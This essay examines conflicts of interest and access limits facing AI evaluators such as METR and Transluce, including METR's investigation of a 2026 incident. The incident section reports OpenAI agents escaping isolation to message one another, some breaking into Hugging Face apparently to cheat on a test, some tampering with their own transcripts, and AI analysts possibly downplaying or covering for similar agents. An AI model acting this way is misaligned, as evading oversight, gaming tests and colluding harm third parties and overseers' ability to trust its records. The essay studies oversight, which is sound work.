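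Readers know this because Transluce promises to publish the percentages every year, and few evaluators disclose as much. But the policy doesn't give the total revenue or the number of donors, and both affect how worried a reader should be. If the 32% came from one person rather than forty, Transluce would have more reason to fear losing a donor whenever it published something unflattering about Anthropic.

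Donations from Anthropic employees may create an even greater conflict of interest when Transluce evaluates OpenAI, because a harsh report on a competitor could help the company where many of Transluce's donors work. In such cases, Transluce's policy requires it to disclose, alongside its findings, any funding from the evaluated developer's immediate competitors or their employees.

The percentages also depend on how Transluce defines an employee. It counts donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there at the time of the gift. The 32% therefore excludes gifts from outside investors and from former Anthropic employees, even those who left recently and own valuable shares. The proportion of Transluce's income that comes from people who gain when Anthropic gains could be higher than 32%.

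Neither organisation's choice is obviously better. METR's rule is simpler to explain and removes a conflict of interest that Transluce has to keep managing, but Transluce gives readers a number. METR's ban can also leave gaps, because it covers current employees, and a donor may own a large stake in an AI company without ever having worked at one.

### Fees and free model use

METR also takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. Transluce's policy allows paid evaluations, but Transluce had not carried out any by 3 November 2026. If it does, it will disclose the payment and require the developer to do so as well. Outsiders could then compare the two statements about the payment. If the developer used a paid evaluation to satisfy a regulator and left out the fee, outsiders could discover the omission from Transluce's report.

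Other evaluators already take money for their work, including Accenture and probably Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. A fixed fee is much less worrying than a payment that depends on the result, but an evaluator that depends on fees still needs the next contract. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that an assessor can come to rely on regular work from one company. They give the example of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

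Almost all evaluators accept free model use, which is harder to classify. An evaluator that paid to test a model would be paying the company it is checking, so free access for the test itself seems fair. METR also uses the "significant free tokens" it gets from companies (tokens are the units in which companies measure and bill model use) for research and engineering. Tokens used for METR's own software work save it money, which makes them closer to a donation.

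METR discloses the tokens but not how much they are worth. A million dollars' worth would hardly matter to an organisation that has just raised $71 million, but ten million a year might. One METR page lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as having provided access and tokens, while another gives Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples. Neither list is presented as complete, so they don't contradict each other, but a reader would need both pages to learn about all six companies. Transluce promises to disclose computing credits in each piece of research that uses them, so readers of that research wouldn't have to look elsewhere.

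In their study of who controls the resources that evaluations depend on, Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. By this reasoning, METR's $71 million gives it more independence than free tokens worth the same amount would.

### Job talks during an assessment of Anthropic

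On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The answer to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment was "No", but Bak-Coleman, a researcher and the most detailed critic of evaluators' conflict rules, reports that one of the evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job.

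The answer was accurate, because someone discussing a job does not yet work there. METR disclosed the job talks among the transparency disclosures in the assessment's account of its process, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. A reader who looked only at the checklist would not have learned about the talks.

METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports, so it had a reason to say more than the checklist required. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the policy's test, in which staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Job talks with the company being assessed would probably reduce most people's trust that much.

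The example supports half of Bak-Coleman's complaint. As he says, the specific question missed an important tie. But the evaluator disclosed the tie anyway, and outsiders could read about it the day the report came out. By contrast, the FrontierMath contract kept Epoch AI from naming its funder.

Readers also need to know when the talks took place, who started them, what the evaluator worked on, and whether METR took any of that work away, none of which Bak-Coleman's example includes. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR analysed data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. The timing of the talks matters because an approach in August could have affected what the evaluator chose to look into, while one in the last week, after the team had settled its conclusions, could hardly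 have affected those conclusions.

The financial stakes can be large for an individual evaluator even if they are small for the organisation. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 a year and the developer would pay her four times as much. The move would be worth an extra $600,000 a year to her, before counting any shares. If she thinks a friendlier report would raise her chance of an offer by ten percentage points, writing one has an expected value to her of $60,000 for each year she would stay. Few evaluators would take a $60,000 payment from a developer without disclosing it. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so shares offered to a new employee might have been worth a great deal.

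There is no evidence that the talks changed METR's report. In it, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the company's work was accelerating. That criticism makes it unlikely that METR covered up problems for Anthropic, but outsiders can't know whether METR's report would have been harsher without the talks.

Transluce's minimum rule might not have removed the evaluator either. Under that rule, people can't evaluate a developer's systems if they work for the developer or have a significant financial interest in it, which doesn't cover someone hoping for a job there. Transluce does require staff to report potential conflicts, and it can recuse people for other reasons or have somebody check their work more closely, so the result would depend on a manager's judgement.

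Readers learn about job talks only if the employee is honest with the evaluator and the evaluator is honest with the public. If employees report 7 of every 10 approaches and evaluators publish 9 of every 10 they hear about, readers learn of 63%. A reader who saw a 20% chance of hidden job talks could then lower that estimate to about 8% after reading a report that declares none. Reading only the answer to AEF-1's employment question should leave the estimate at 20%, because job talks don't affect that answer.

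### Former employees and relatives' shares

Bak-Coleman's other examples are people who worked for OpenAI and later helped evaluate it. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor in its GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated how GPT-4o and other models behave in conversations about mental health. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, where he worked on the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his old job.

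Both cases follow the rules, because the question covers only people who hold two jobs at once. They are still awkward for AEF-1, because the AI Evaluator Forum cites METR's report and what appears to be the same Transluce mental health evaluation as early examples of the standard in use.

Medical and scientific journals ask about recent interests as well as current ones. Bak-Coleman points to the journal PNAS, which treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. Cunningham's website already described his move in September 2025, so METR published the report well within such a period.

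Having worked at an AI company is not evidence that an evaluator is biased. A former employee may feel loyal to the company or may have left angry, and either way knows better than most where to look. Koivula and Tlaie expect some of the technical talent for assessments to come from AI companies, but they point out that people who leave usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. A reader who learns only that an evaluator used to work at a company would not know whether the evaluator still owns shares in it.

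AEF-1 has questions about shares, but its specific wording on relatives seems to cover only spouses, equivalent partners and dependants. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in a company to his sister, leaves to set up an evaluation organisation with their father's money, and gets a job offer from her while he is evaluating the company. He argues that no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this.

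He is right about the questions, though the general duty to disclose would plainly apply to a man whose sister holds his old shares and is offering him a job. An evaluator that wanted to hide such ties could still try to claim it had followed the standard, and its critics would have to argue over the meaning of "relevant". A question about gifts of shares and about siblings and parents would make that claim harder to defend.

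Transluce's policy covers the same relatives and no others. Its minimum recusal rule also applies only to interests in the developer being evaluated, so someone with a large holding in Anthropic could still help evaluate OpenAI unless Transluce decided otherwise.

AEF-1 has a similar gap for whole organisations. Section 2.2 forbids control by the developer under test but not by its rivals, so Anthropic could in theory control an evaluator that tests OpenAI. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim this has happened, but he notes that Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors. The evaluators' open letter of September 2026 is stricter than their standard here, because its proposed ban on ownership by leading AI companies would also cover competitors.

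### Donors with a stake in AI

In his first post, on 28 November, Bak-Coleman made a broader argument about the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. He wrote that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has put a lot of money into reducing risks from AI. People also move among the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, and now heads Guidelight, a forum member. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

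He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies in place of AI companies and a charity between them and their environmental inspectors, and asks whether anyone would call those inspectors independent. He says his point concerns the structure and public trust in it, not what any individual has done.

People involved in the forum pointed him to AEF-1. That is the only reply he reports, and it prompted his second post, on 3 December, which went through the standard's gaps. It was a weak reply to the first post because AEF-1 sets conditions for particular evaluations, whereas he was asking who pays for the organisations that carry them out. He argues that the standard allows donors' stakes in AI companies to go undisclosed.

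METR's test doesn't settle the matter either. Bak-Coleman applies it to the whole network of funders, but the test as he quotes it concerns conflicts of "staff working on the risk assessment". One could reasonably ask the same question about a large donor, but METR would still be the one answering it. Any test that relies on an organisation to imagine what outsiders think has this limit.

The oil comparison is imperfect because a donor who made money from oil has little reason to want an inspector to exaggerate the danger. Donors who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe may prefer alarming results, even if they also own shares in a company that those results would hurt. Their influence could push an evaluator in either direction, or in different directions on different questions. Evaluators should still disclose these donors' investments, because a reader who suspects METR of exaggerating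 and one who suspects it of going easy on Anthropic would both want to know what its largest donors believe and own.

An evaluator could start by asking each donor who supplies more than, say, 5% of its income whether stakes in AI companies make up a large part of the donor's wealth, and publishing the answer. It would not need to list anyone's investments. The threshold would spare small donors, and the evaluator could decline a gift from anyone who refused to answer.

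### The wish to be invited back

Every evaluator that depends on a developer's permission has a reason to keep the developer happy. Adan and colleagues draw on the researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who depend on industry's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that put their future access at risk, even if nobody censors them. NPR described an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess.

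An evaluator can work with the same developer repeatedly. METR's list of updates from October 2025 to November 2026 includes seven evaluations or reviews of Anthropic's models, reports and monitoring systems, in addition to the assessment of acceleration. METR doesn't charge for this work, but access to Anthropic contributes to its influence and helps it raise money.

The list also contains some evidence that an evaluator can find problems and still keep working with the company. In March 2026 a METR employee found several new weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and Anthropic continued to work with METR afterwards. A company has good reasons to welcome such findings because it can fix the weaknesses, but it might be less welcoming to an evaluator that concluded its next model was too dangerous to release.

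Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this pressure, and he is largely right. Disclosure helps readers tell conflicted evaluators from others, but anyone who needs a developer's permission has this conflict. If all these evaluators disclosed in their reports that they would like to work with the company again, it would be true but wouldn't help readers distinguish between them.

The evaluators' letter comes closer to a remedy. In it, they demand protection from retaliation for unflattering conclusions, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue if a developer takes offence. But a developer rarely has to explain why it didn't invite an evaluator back. It can say it wanted different expertise this time, which the evaluators themselves encourage by asking developers to use several evaluators.

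Longer arrangements would reduce the pressure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that embedded assessments run continuously under terms agreed in advance, rather than as one-off assessments held when the developer chooses. An evaluator with a three-year right of access would not need a new invitation for each assessment. It would still depend on the developer for renewal in year three, unless someone else chose the evaluator, as the regulator's software chooses auditors for Gujarat's factories.

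### Better questions and cooling-off periods

The easiest fix would be to rewrite AEF-1's employment question to ask whether anyone who worked on the evaluation had, in the past 48 months, worked for the developer or a competitor, taken money from either, or discussed a job with either. All three of Bak-Coleman's career examples could then produce a "Yes", depending on when Hewitt did his consulting. In a field this small, many reports would list several such ties, so the form would need space for dates and for what the evaluator did about each one. A "Yes" with a sensible explanation should count in an evaluator's favour.

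Evaluators also need an option between ignoring a conflict of interest and removing the person from the work. On the panels that write medical guidelines for the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, a member with a tie to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. An AI evaluator could similarly let a former OpenAI engineer explain how OpenAI's systems work but leave the conclusions to colleagues. This would work less well for someone discussing a job with the developer, because she could still influence the evaluation by choosing what to explain.

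Cooling-off periods go further, but their value depends on which employers they cover. Charnock and colleagues list contractual cooling-off periods as one way to protect a developer's secrets from evaluators who have seen them. A clause written only for that purpose would keep someone who had evaluated Anthropic's models from taking a job at OpenAI. It might not stop her from joining Anthropic, which is the move that threatens her independence. An outsider who hears that an evaluator has a cooling-off period should ask whether it covers the developer she evaluates.

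A cooling-off rule would also face a legal obstacle, because METR, Anthropic and OpenAI are all in the San Francisco Bay Area and California law voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job. The rule might therefore have to rest on the developer's public promise not to recruit its evaluators for a year, and that too could face a legal challenge. The rule would also make it harder for evaluation organizations to hire, since some good researchers would refuse a job that kept them from moving to the best-paying employers in their field.

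Limits on evaluators' other business with AI companies address the problem that Koivula and Tlaie illustrate with Arthur Andersen. The evaluators' letter would bar embedded evaluators from "other significant commercial business" with AI companies. In the ordinary sense of "significant", this would probably rule out Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools. But the letter gives no figure, and a consulting firm could argue that business worth tens of millions is insignificant beside its total revenue. A cap in dollars, or as a share of what the AI company pays for the evaluation, would avoid that argument.

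Koivula and Tlaie's preferred model is Germany's TÜV. It began after a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The owners still paid for the inspections, but no single owner could cut off the inspectors' funding. AI has far fewer developers, so each would supply a larger part of a similar association's budget and have more influence over it.

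### Which ties outsiders can check

Outsiders can check some of these declarations against other records. American nonprofits file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which anyone can read. It separates donations from money earned by selling services, so a nonprofit that claimed to take no fees would have trouble hiding a large one. The public copies normally leave out donors' names, so nobody could use Transluce's return to confirm that 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees.

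Private foundations must list their grants in their tax returns, so an outsider could find a grant there even if the evaluator left it out. Gifts made through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that passes on the donor's money, usually show only the charity's name. The returns also appear months after the year they cover, often too late for anyone reading a new report.

| Tie | Record an outsider could use | What only the parties know |
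|---|---|---|
| Fees for evaluations | The evaluator's tax return, and the developer's own disclosure if it makes one | The contract and any conditions on payment |
| Donations from developers' employees | Almost none, unless the donor or evaluator names them | Names, amounts and what the donors own |
| Grants from foundations | The foundation's tax return | Informal expectations |
| Free model use | The evaluator's reports | Its value and whether the company has threatened to stop it |
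| An evaluator's shares | Rarely any | The size of the holding and when she can sell |
| Past jobs | Personal websites, LinkedIn and system cards | Why she left and what she still owns |
| Job talks | None until she changes jobs | When they began and what each side said |

Outsiders usually can't tell from company records whether an evaluator owns shares in an AI developer. A private American company doesn't usually publish a list of its shareholders. A public one must disclose the holdings of its directors, top executives and largest investors, but not those of an evaluator who kept a few thousand shares from an old job. Transluce states that it owns no equity in AI developers, which an accountant could verify because the statement covers only the organisation's own assets. Transluce has to rely on its staff to report their personal holdings.

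Career histories are the easiest to check. Bak-Coleman found Hewitt's and Cunningham's previous work through their own websites and OpenAI's system card, without needing anyone's permission. He could not have learned about the job talks from those sources.

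## The Hugging Face investigation and the dismissals at OpenAI

A developer's staff often know best which records an evaluator never received. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's main technical contact at the company while METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

In July 2026, during OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking abilities, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to get information that would help them cheat on the test. These findings come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August.

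### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in METR, and the two agreed on terms on 29 July. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and hired Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, as a contractor. The visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back for two days in early August, after they asked how it had assembled the data, and for two more in mid-August, after they reported that the data was incomplete.

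The third and last visit greatly improved the investigators' evidence. Until then, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and written reasoning. In mid-August, OpenAI gave them a set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. METR had no right to the third visit, and without it would have had to base its report on less than a quarter of those transcripts.

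The investigators also received a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for any further data. They could not question the model behind most of the activity. OpenAI told them it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

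METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records. METR's general disclosures include no such figure. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute between the first visit and the last. The increase helped the investigators, but OpenAI, the company under investigation, decided how fast they could work through the evidence.

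OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 word-for-word quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model.

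METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI made no redactions important to the report's conclusions other than those noted in the text. Readers learn much more from this statement than they would from a blacked-out paragraph, but they have to accept METR's judgement of what was important.

OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR admits that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. METR described this pressure in the report itself, whereas critics of evaluators usually have to infer it from the evaluators' circumstances.

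One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing such restrictive conditions. The commenter wanted companies to give investigators the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

### More text than anyone could read

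Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens, they contained about 2 billion words, and one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 65 years to read them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents searched the transcripts for patterns and picked out passages for the investigators to check.

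The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Others adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about and played down plainly malicious behaviour. Greenblatt later wrote, in a post quoted by Mother Jones, that the output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

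GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR therefore could not rule out that its AI analysts had lied to protect agents like themselves. METR noticed no such lies but was not confident that it would have caught them.

These weaknesses affect explanations of why hundreds of agents joined the attack, which depend heavily on judgement, more than they affect simple message counts. METR found that about 7% of the agents tampered with small parts of their own transcripts, apparently as experiments. That figure is probably too low, because the AI search that produced it missed some tampering, including by the agent that started the message board.

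A second team could check the analysis by reading a random sample of the transcripts, but it would need OpenAI's permission. METR's investigators left one detail unconfirmed because they were off the premises, so even they apparently could not consult the transcripts from elsewhere.

### What METR checked and what it took from OpenAI

To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 is large enough for this purpose, because if 3% of the messages had come from agents outside the dataset, the chance of drawing none of them would be 0.97^100, or about 5%.

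The test could not detect everything, because both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI, and the sample could not include messages missing from the board's copy. The investigators found that some agents had communicated elsewhere, but thought these communications were a small part of the total.

Hugging Face, which had its own record, reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access that day. METR could confirm very little else against a record from outside OpenAI.

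| Claim | Basis in METR's report |
|---|---|
| About 700 agents took part in the attack | METR's analysis of messages and transcripts, with heavy use of AI |
| Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July | OpenAI's transcripts and Hugging Face's own account |
| The transcripts were unredacted | OpenAI's attestation; METR noticed no sign of redaction |
| No critical steps were missing between 26 June and 6 July | OpenAI's attestation; METR saw one transcript from before 6 July |
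| OpenAI did not intend to release the main model | OpenAI's statement |
| The copy of the message board was unaltered | Probably true, but METR could not rule out changes by the agents |

The problem in the last row is unusual because OpenAI could have handed over everything it had and still given METR an altered record. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of some of the systems that held it.

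OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on the same day as METR's report, attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. METR's evidence supports the attribution to the prototype, since instances of that model made up about 95% of the agents in the attack. But METR learned from OpenAI that the company did not intend to release the model, so the two reports' agreement about OpenAI's intent adds no evidence.

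The reports also cover different periods. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour back to May, more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted missing several warning signs. METR could not assess either point, because OpenAI had set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July and METR had agreed to exclude OpenAI's safeguards and response.

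METR had wanted to ask more questions than its agreement with OpenAI covered. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for investigations that would trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and test whether a developer's planned fixes would work. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but accepted that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. Six of the seven questions in the agreement were close to questions in the proposal, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

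METR's narrower investigation still gave the public 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, along with paraphrases. OpenAI's report quoted almost none of that reasoning, as the LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out. Without METR's quotations and paraphrases, readers would have had to rely on OpenAI's description of what the agents were trying to do.

### The leak inquiry

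The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. METR's access had caused friction inside OpenAI. Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access.

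Mikita Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Before joining OpenAI, he and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to read a model's written reasoning, because the reasoning can reveal misbehaviour. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team who had publicly called for AI development to slow down.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. Within weeks, OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security team questioned Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. It found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to an outside researcher. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three.

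Balesni says OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate the company, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

### What the researchers and OpenAI say

Korbak wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), in The Indian Express, quotes his post in full. He says in the post that OpenAI gave no details or other reasons and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". Korbak believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning, over several months, that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

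Balesni's account is similar. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denies. He also says that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt.

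OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says the company gave her access for recruiting and never removed it, although she had asked it to nearly a year earlier. By her account, she opened one sensitive message by mistake in September, reported it immediately and didn't share its contents.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that all three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, covered in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it described a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. It did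 not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI later told the Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, so it is unclear what it did object to.

Both accounts have gaps. OpenAI has not publicly identified any information that any of the three mishandled. Korbak wrote in October that OpenAI had given him no details, but he and Balesni told the Journal that OpenAI's leaders had cited their use of disappearing messages. He may have been describing separate conversations, but a complaint about using an unapproved channel that leaves no record is more specific than his first post suggested.

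### Documents that could settle the dispute

The order of events fits both accounts. A company looking for a leak about its model designs would naturally question the employees in closest contact with the suspected leaker, who were safety researchers working with outsiders. But OpenAI could also have used the inquiry as an excuse to get rid of outspoken employees. Or it could have had a genuine complaint about their conduct and been less forgiving because they were critics.

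OpenAI's silence about the details of the dismissals is little evidence either way. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, is highly critical of the company but grants that it may have legal, ethical and practical reasons for not explaining itself. If a reader starts with a 50% chance that the dismissals were justified, and an employer with good grounds would publish proof 10% of the time, then by the earlier formula for missing documents, silence lowers the estimate only to 47%.

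thezvi also points to OpenAI's history. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former researcher, has said that OpenAI fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to its board. Someone who believes him may reasonably start with less than 50%, but his case is not evidence about what Korbak, Balesni or Wang did.

Several documents would be much more informative:

- OpenAI's written rules on Signal and on contact with outside evaluators, as they stood before the inquiry.
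- The security team's findings about each person, including what information it believed they had mishandled.
- The authorisation that Balesni says he received, along with the version of the proposal he sent to Greenblatt.
- Wang's request to remove her email access, and the log of which messages she opened.
- Records of what happened to the other employees whom the security team questioned.

The last of these may be the most useful for judging OpenAI's motive. If employees who had never criticised the company also used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, that would support the researchers' account. OpenAI's account would be more convincing if it has ever fired such employees for the same thing.

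The Signal messages may no longer exist. Korbak defends disappearing messages as basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect secrets if somebody steals a phone. But they also deleted the record that could have shown whether he and Balesni followed the rules, which makes it hard for either them or OpenAI to prove their case.

Even a government may struggle to get documents from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

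### Employees as a check on data sharing

METR's investigation shows how much an evaluator can learn from staff. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, before the period METR could examine. Another said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. This training may have caused the behaviour, but METR had agreed not to investigate that possibility. METR could publish both claims as staff statements, and anyone with the power to investigate further now knows what to ask for.

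Employees can also be wrong, bear a grudge, or know only their own part of the company, so their statements are most useful as leads. If an employee tells an evaluator that a second set of transcripts exists, the evaluator can request it rather than rely on the employee's description of it.

These leads become much rarer if employees are afraid. Suppose ten people know that a company withheld a file, and each has an independent 10% chance of telling the evaluator. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If fear lowers each person's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one tells the evaluator falls to about 18%. The evaluator would receive the same records, but fewer people would mention what was missing.

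Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying this, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But the dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because the remaining employees don't know exactly what the three did wrong, so they can't tell which conversations with an evaluator would get them fired.

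OpenAI has legitimate reasons to control what its staff say. A rival that learned how Astra works could copy it, and a company that expects evaluators to leak will give fewer of them access. Anthropic, which gave METR broader access in October, also told employees not to share its model architectures. But a model's design can also be safety data. Whether Astra writes down less of its reasoning matters as much to an evaluator who relies on that reasoning to catch misbehaviour as it does to OpenAI's competitors.

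In their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules could list the subjects staff may discuss, name the person who approves exceptions, and set up a channel that saves every message. A permanent record would help protect honest employees from false accusations and help the company prove a real leak.

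Some employees would also be less candid if their managers could read their chats with evaluators, since few people would mention a withheld file there. The evaluator could keep the only copy of the chats under a confidentiality agreement, and release messages only if an agreed third party found good reason to suspect a leak. Evaluators could also publish how many of their requests for records or interviews the company refused, which would reveal no secrets and would not require any employee to speak up.

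The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI has continued to work with METR, which was one of the four assessors that signed agreements with the company in November. But Mother Jones reports that under the agreement with Apollo Research, another of the four, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to.

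## METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September, Amodei pledged that embedded evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", but Anthropic still had to agree on terms with them. In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the private talks said the companies were still asking on 5 October for strict editorial control.

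The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A third person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, pointed out that a company's most valuable secrets can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

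Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, so it may have described some of them. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. Anthropic therefore confirmed part of the story. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had already moved on by 8 October.

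The sources were anonymous, and Reuters did not report seeing any drafts from the talks. It did see an existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Without the leak, the public would have known about the promise in September and the agreement in October, but not that Anthropic had asked for more control in between.

### The terms of 15 October

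Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". According to Clubic, a French technology site, six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic also reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment, the problem of getting models to do what their developers intend.

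METR's team can't see customer data, Anthropic's confidential exchanges with its lawyers, or the architecture (internal design) of its models. Few people would object to withholding customer data, but withholding the legal exchanges could matter after an incident, because they may contain the frankest account of what went wrong.

Anthropic excludes architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. But a model's design can be safety data as well as a trade secret, as with OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic says it will generally try to share details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. However, Anthropic would judge the stakes, and METR might not know enough to dispute its judgment.

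The six also work separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means most of METR's staff can't check the reports METR will publish under its own name.

Six people is a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports. If they could read one in every 20 relevant documents, chosen at random, they would have a 5% chance of seeing a problem that appears in only one document and a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of seeing one that appears in 20. In practice they should do better, because they can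 search the systems and ask staff where to look, but they could still easily miss small problems that few people wrote about.

### How Anthropic can remove a passage

The redaction process for METR's reports works roughly as follows:

1. The agreement sets out in advance a few narrow categories of information that Anthropic may remove.
2. METR decides what to conclude about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and writes its report.
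3. Anthropic can require METR to take out passages that fall into those categories. It can't veto the report.
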